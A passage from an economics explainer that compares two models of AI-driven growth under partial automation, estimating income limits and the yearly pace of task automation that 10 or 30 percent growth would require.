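Despite these differences, the two models give similar results if automation stops partway. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people always do some essential tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which is assumed to be 0.5 percent a year. In Davidson and colleagues' model, growth explodes despite bottlenecks only if machines keep taking over tasks quickly. A fixed share of automated tasks therefore limits output. If the share keeps rising, growth depends on whether automation outpaces the growing importance of the remaining tasks.

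The limit on income may be high. If machines went from doing 81 percent of tasks to doing 97 percent, at almost no cost, the workforce could concentrate on 3 percent of tasks instead of 19 percent. By Jones and Tonetti's formulas, with σ = 0.3, income per person would rise about 18-fold before growth faded. An economy growing by 10 percent a year would take about 30 years to reach that level. So even if a few tasks stay human forever, that alone doesn't show that growth will be slow in the meantime.

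Sustaining faster growth is harder than AI's progress on computer-based tasks may suggest, because it depends on automating tasks across the whole economy. With σ = 0.3 and people improving by 0.5 percent a year, sustained growth of 10 percent a year in income per person would require machines to take over almost 7 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, four times the historical rate. Growth of 30 percent would require about 21 percent. Those tasks include writing code, but also recruiting trial patients, installing chip-making equipment and caring for people with dementia.
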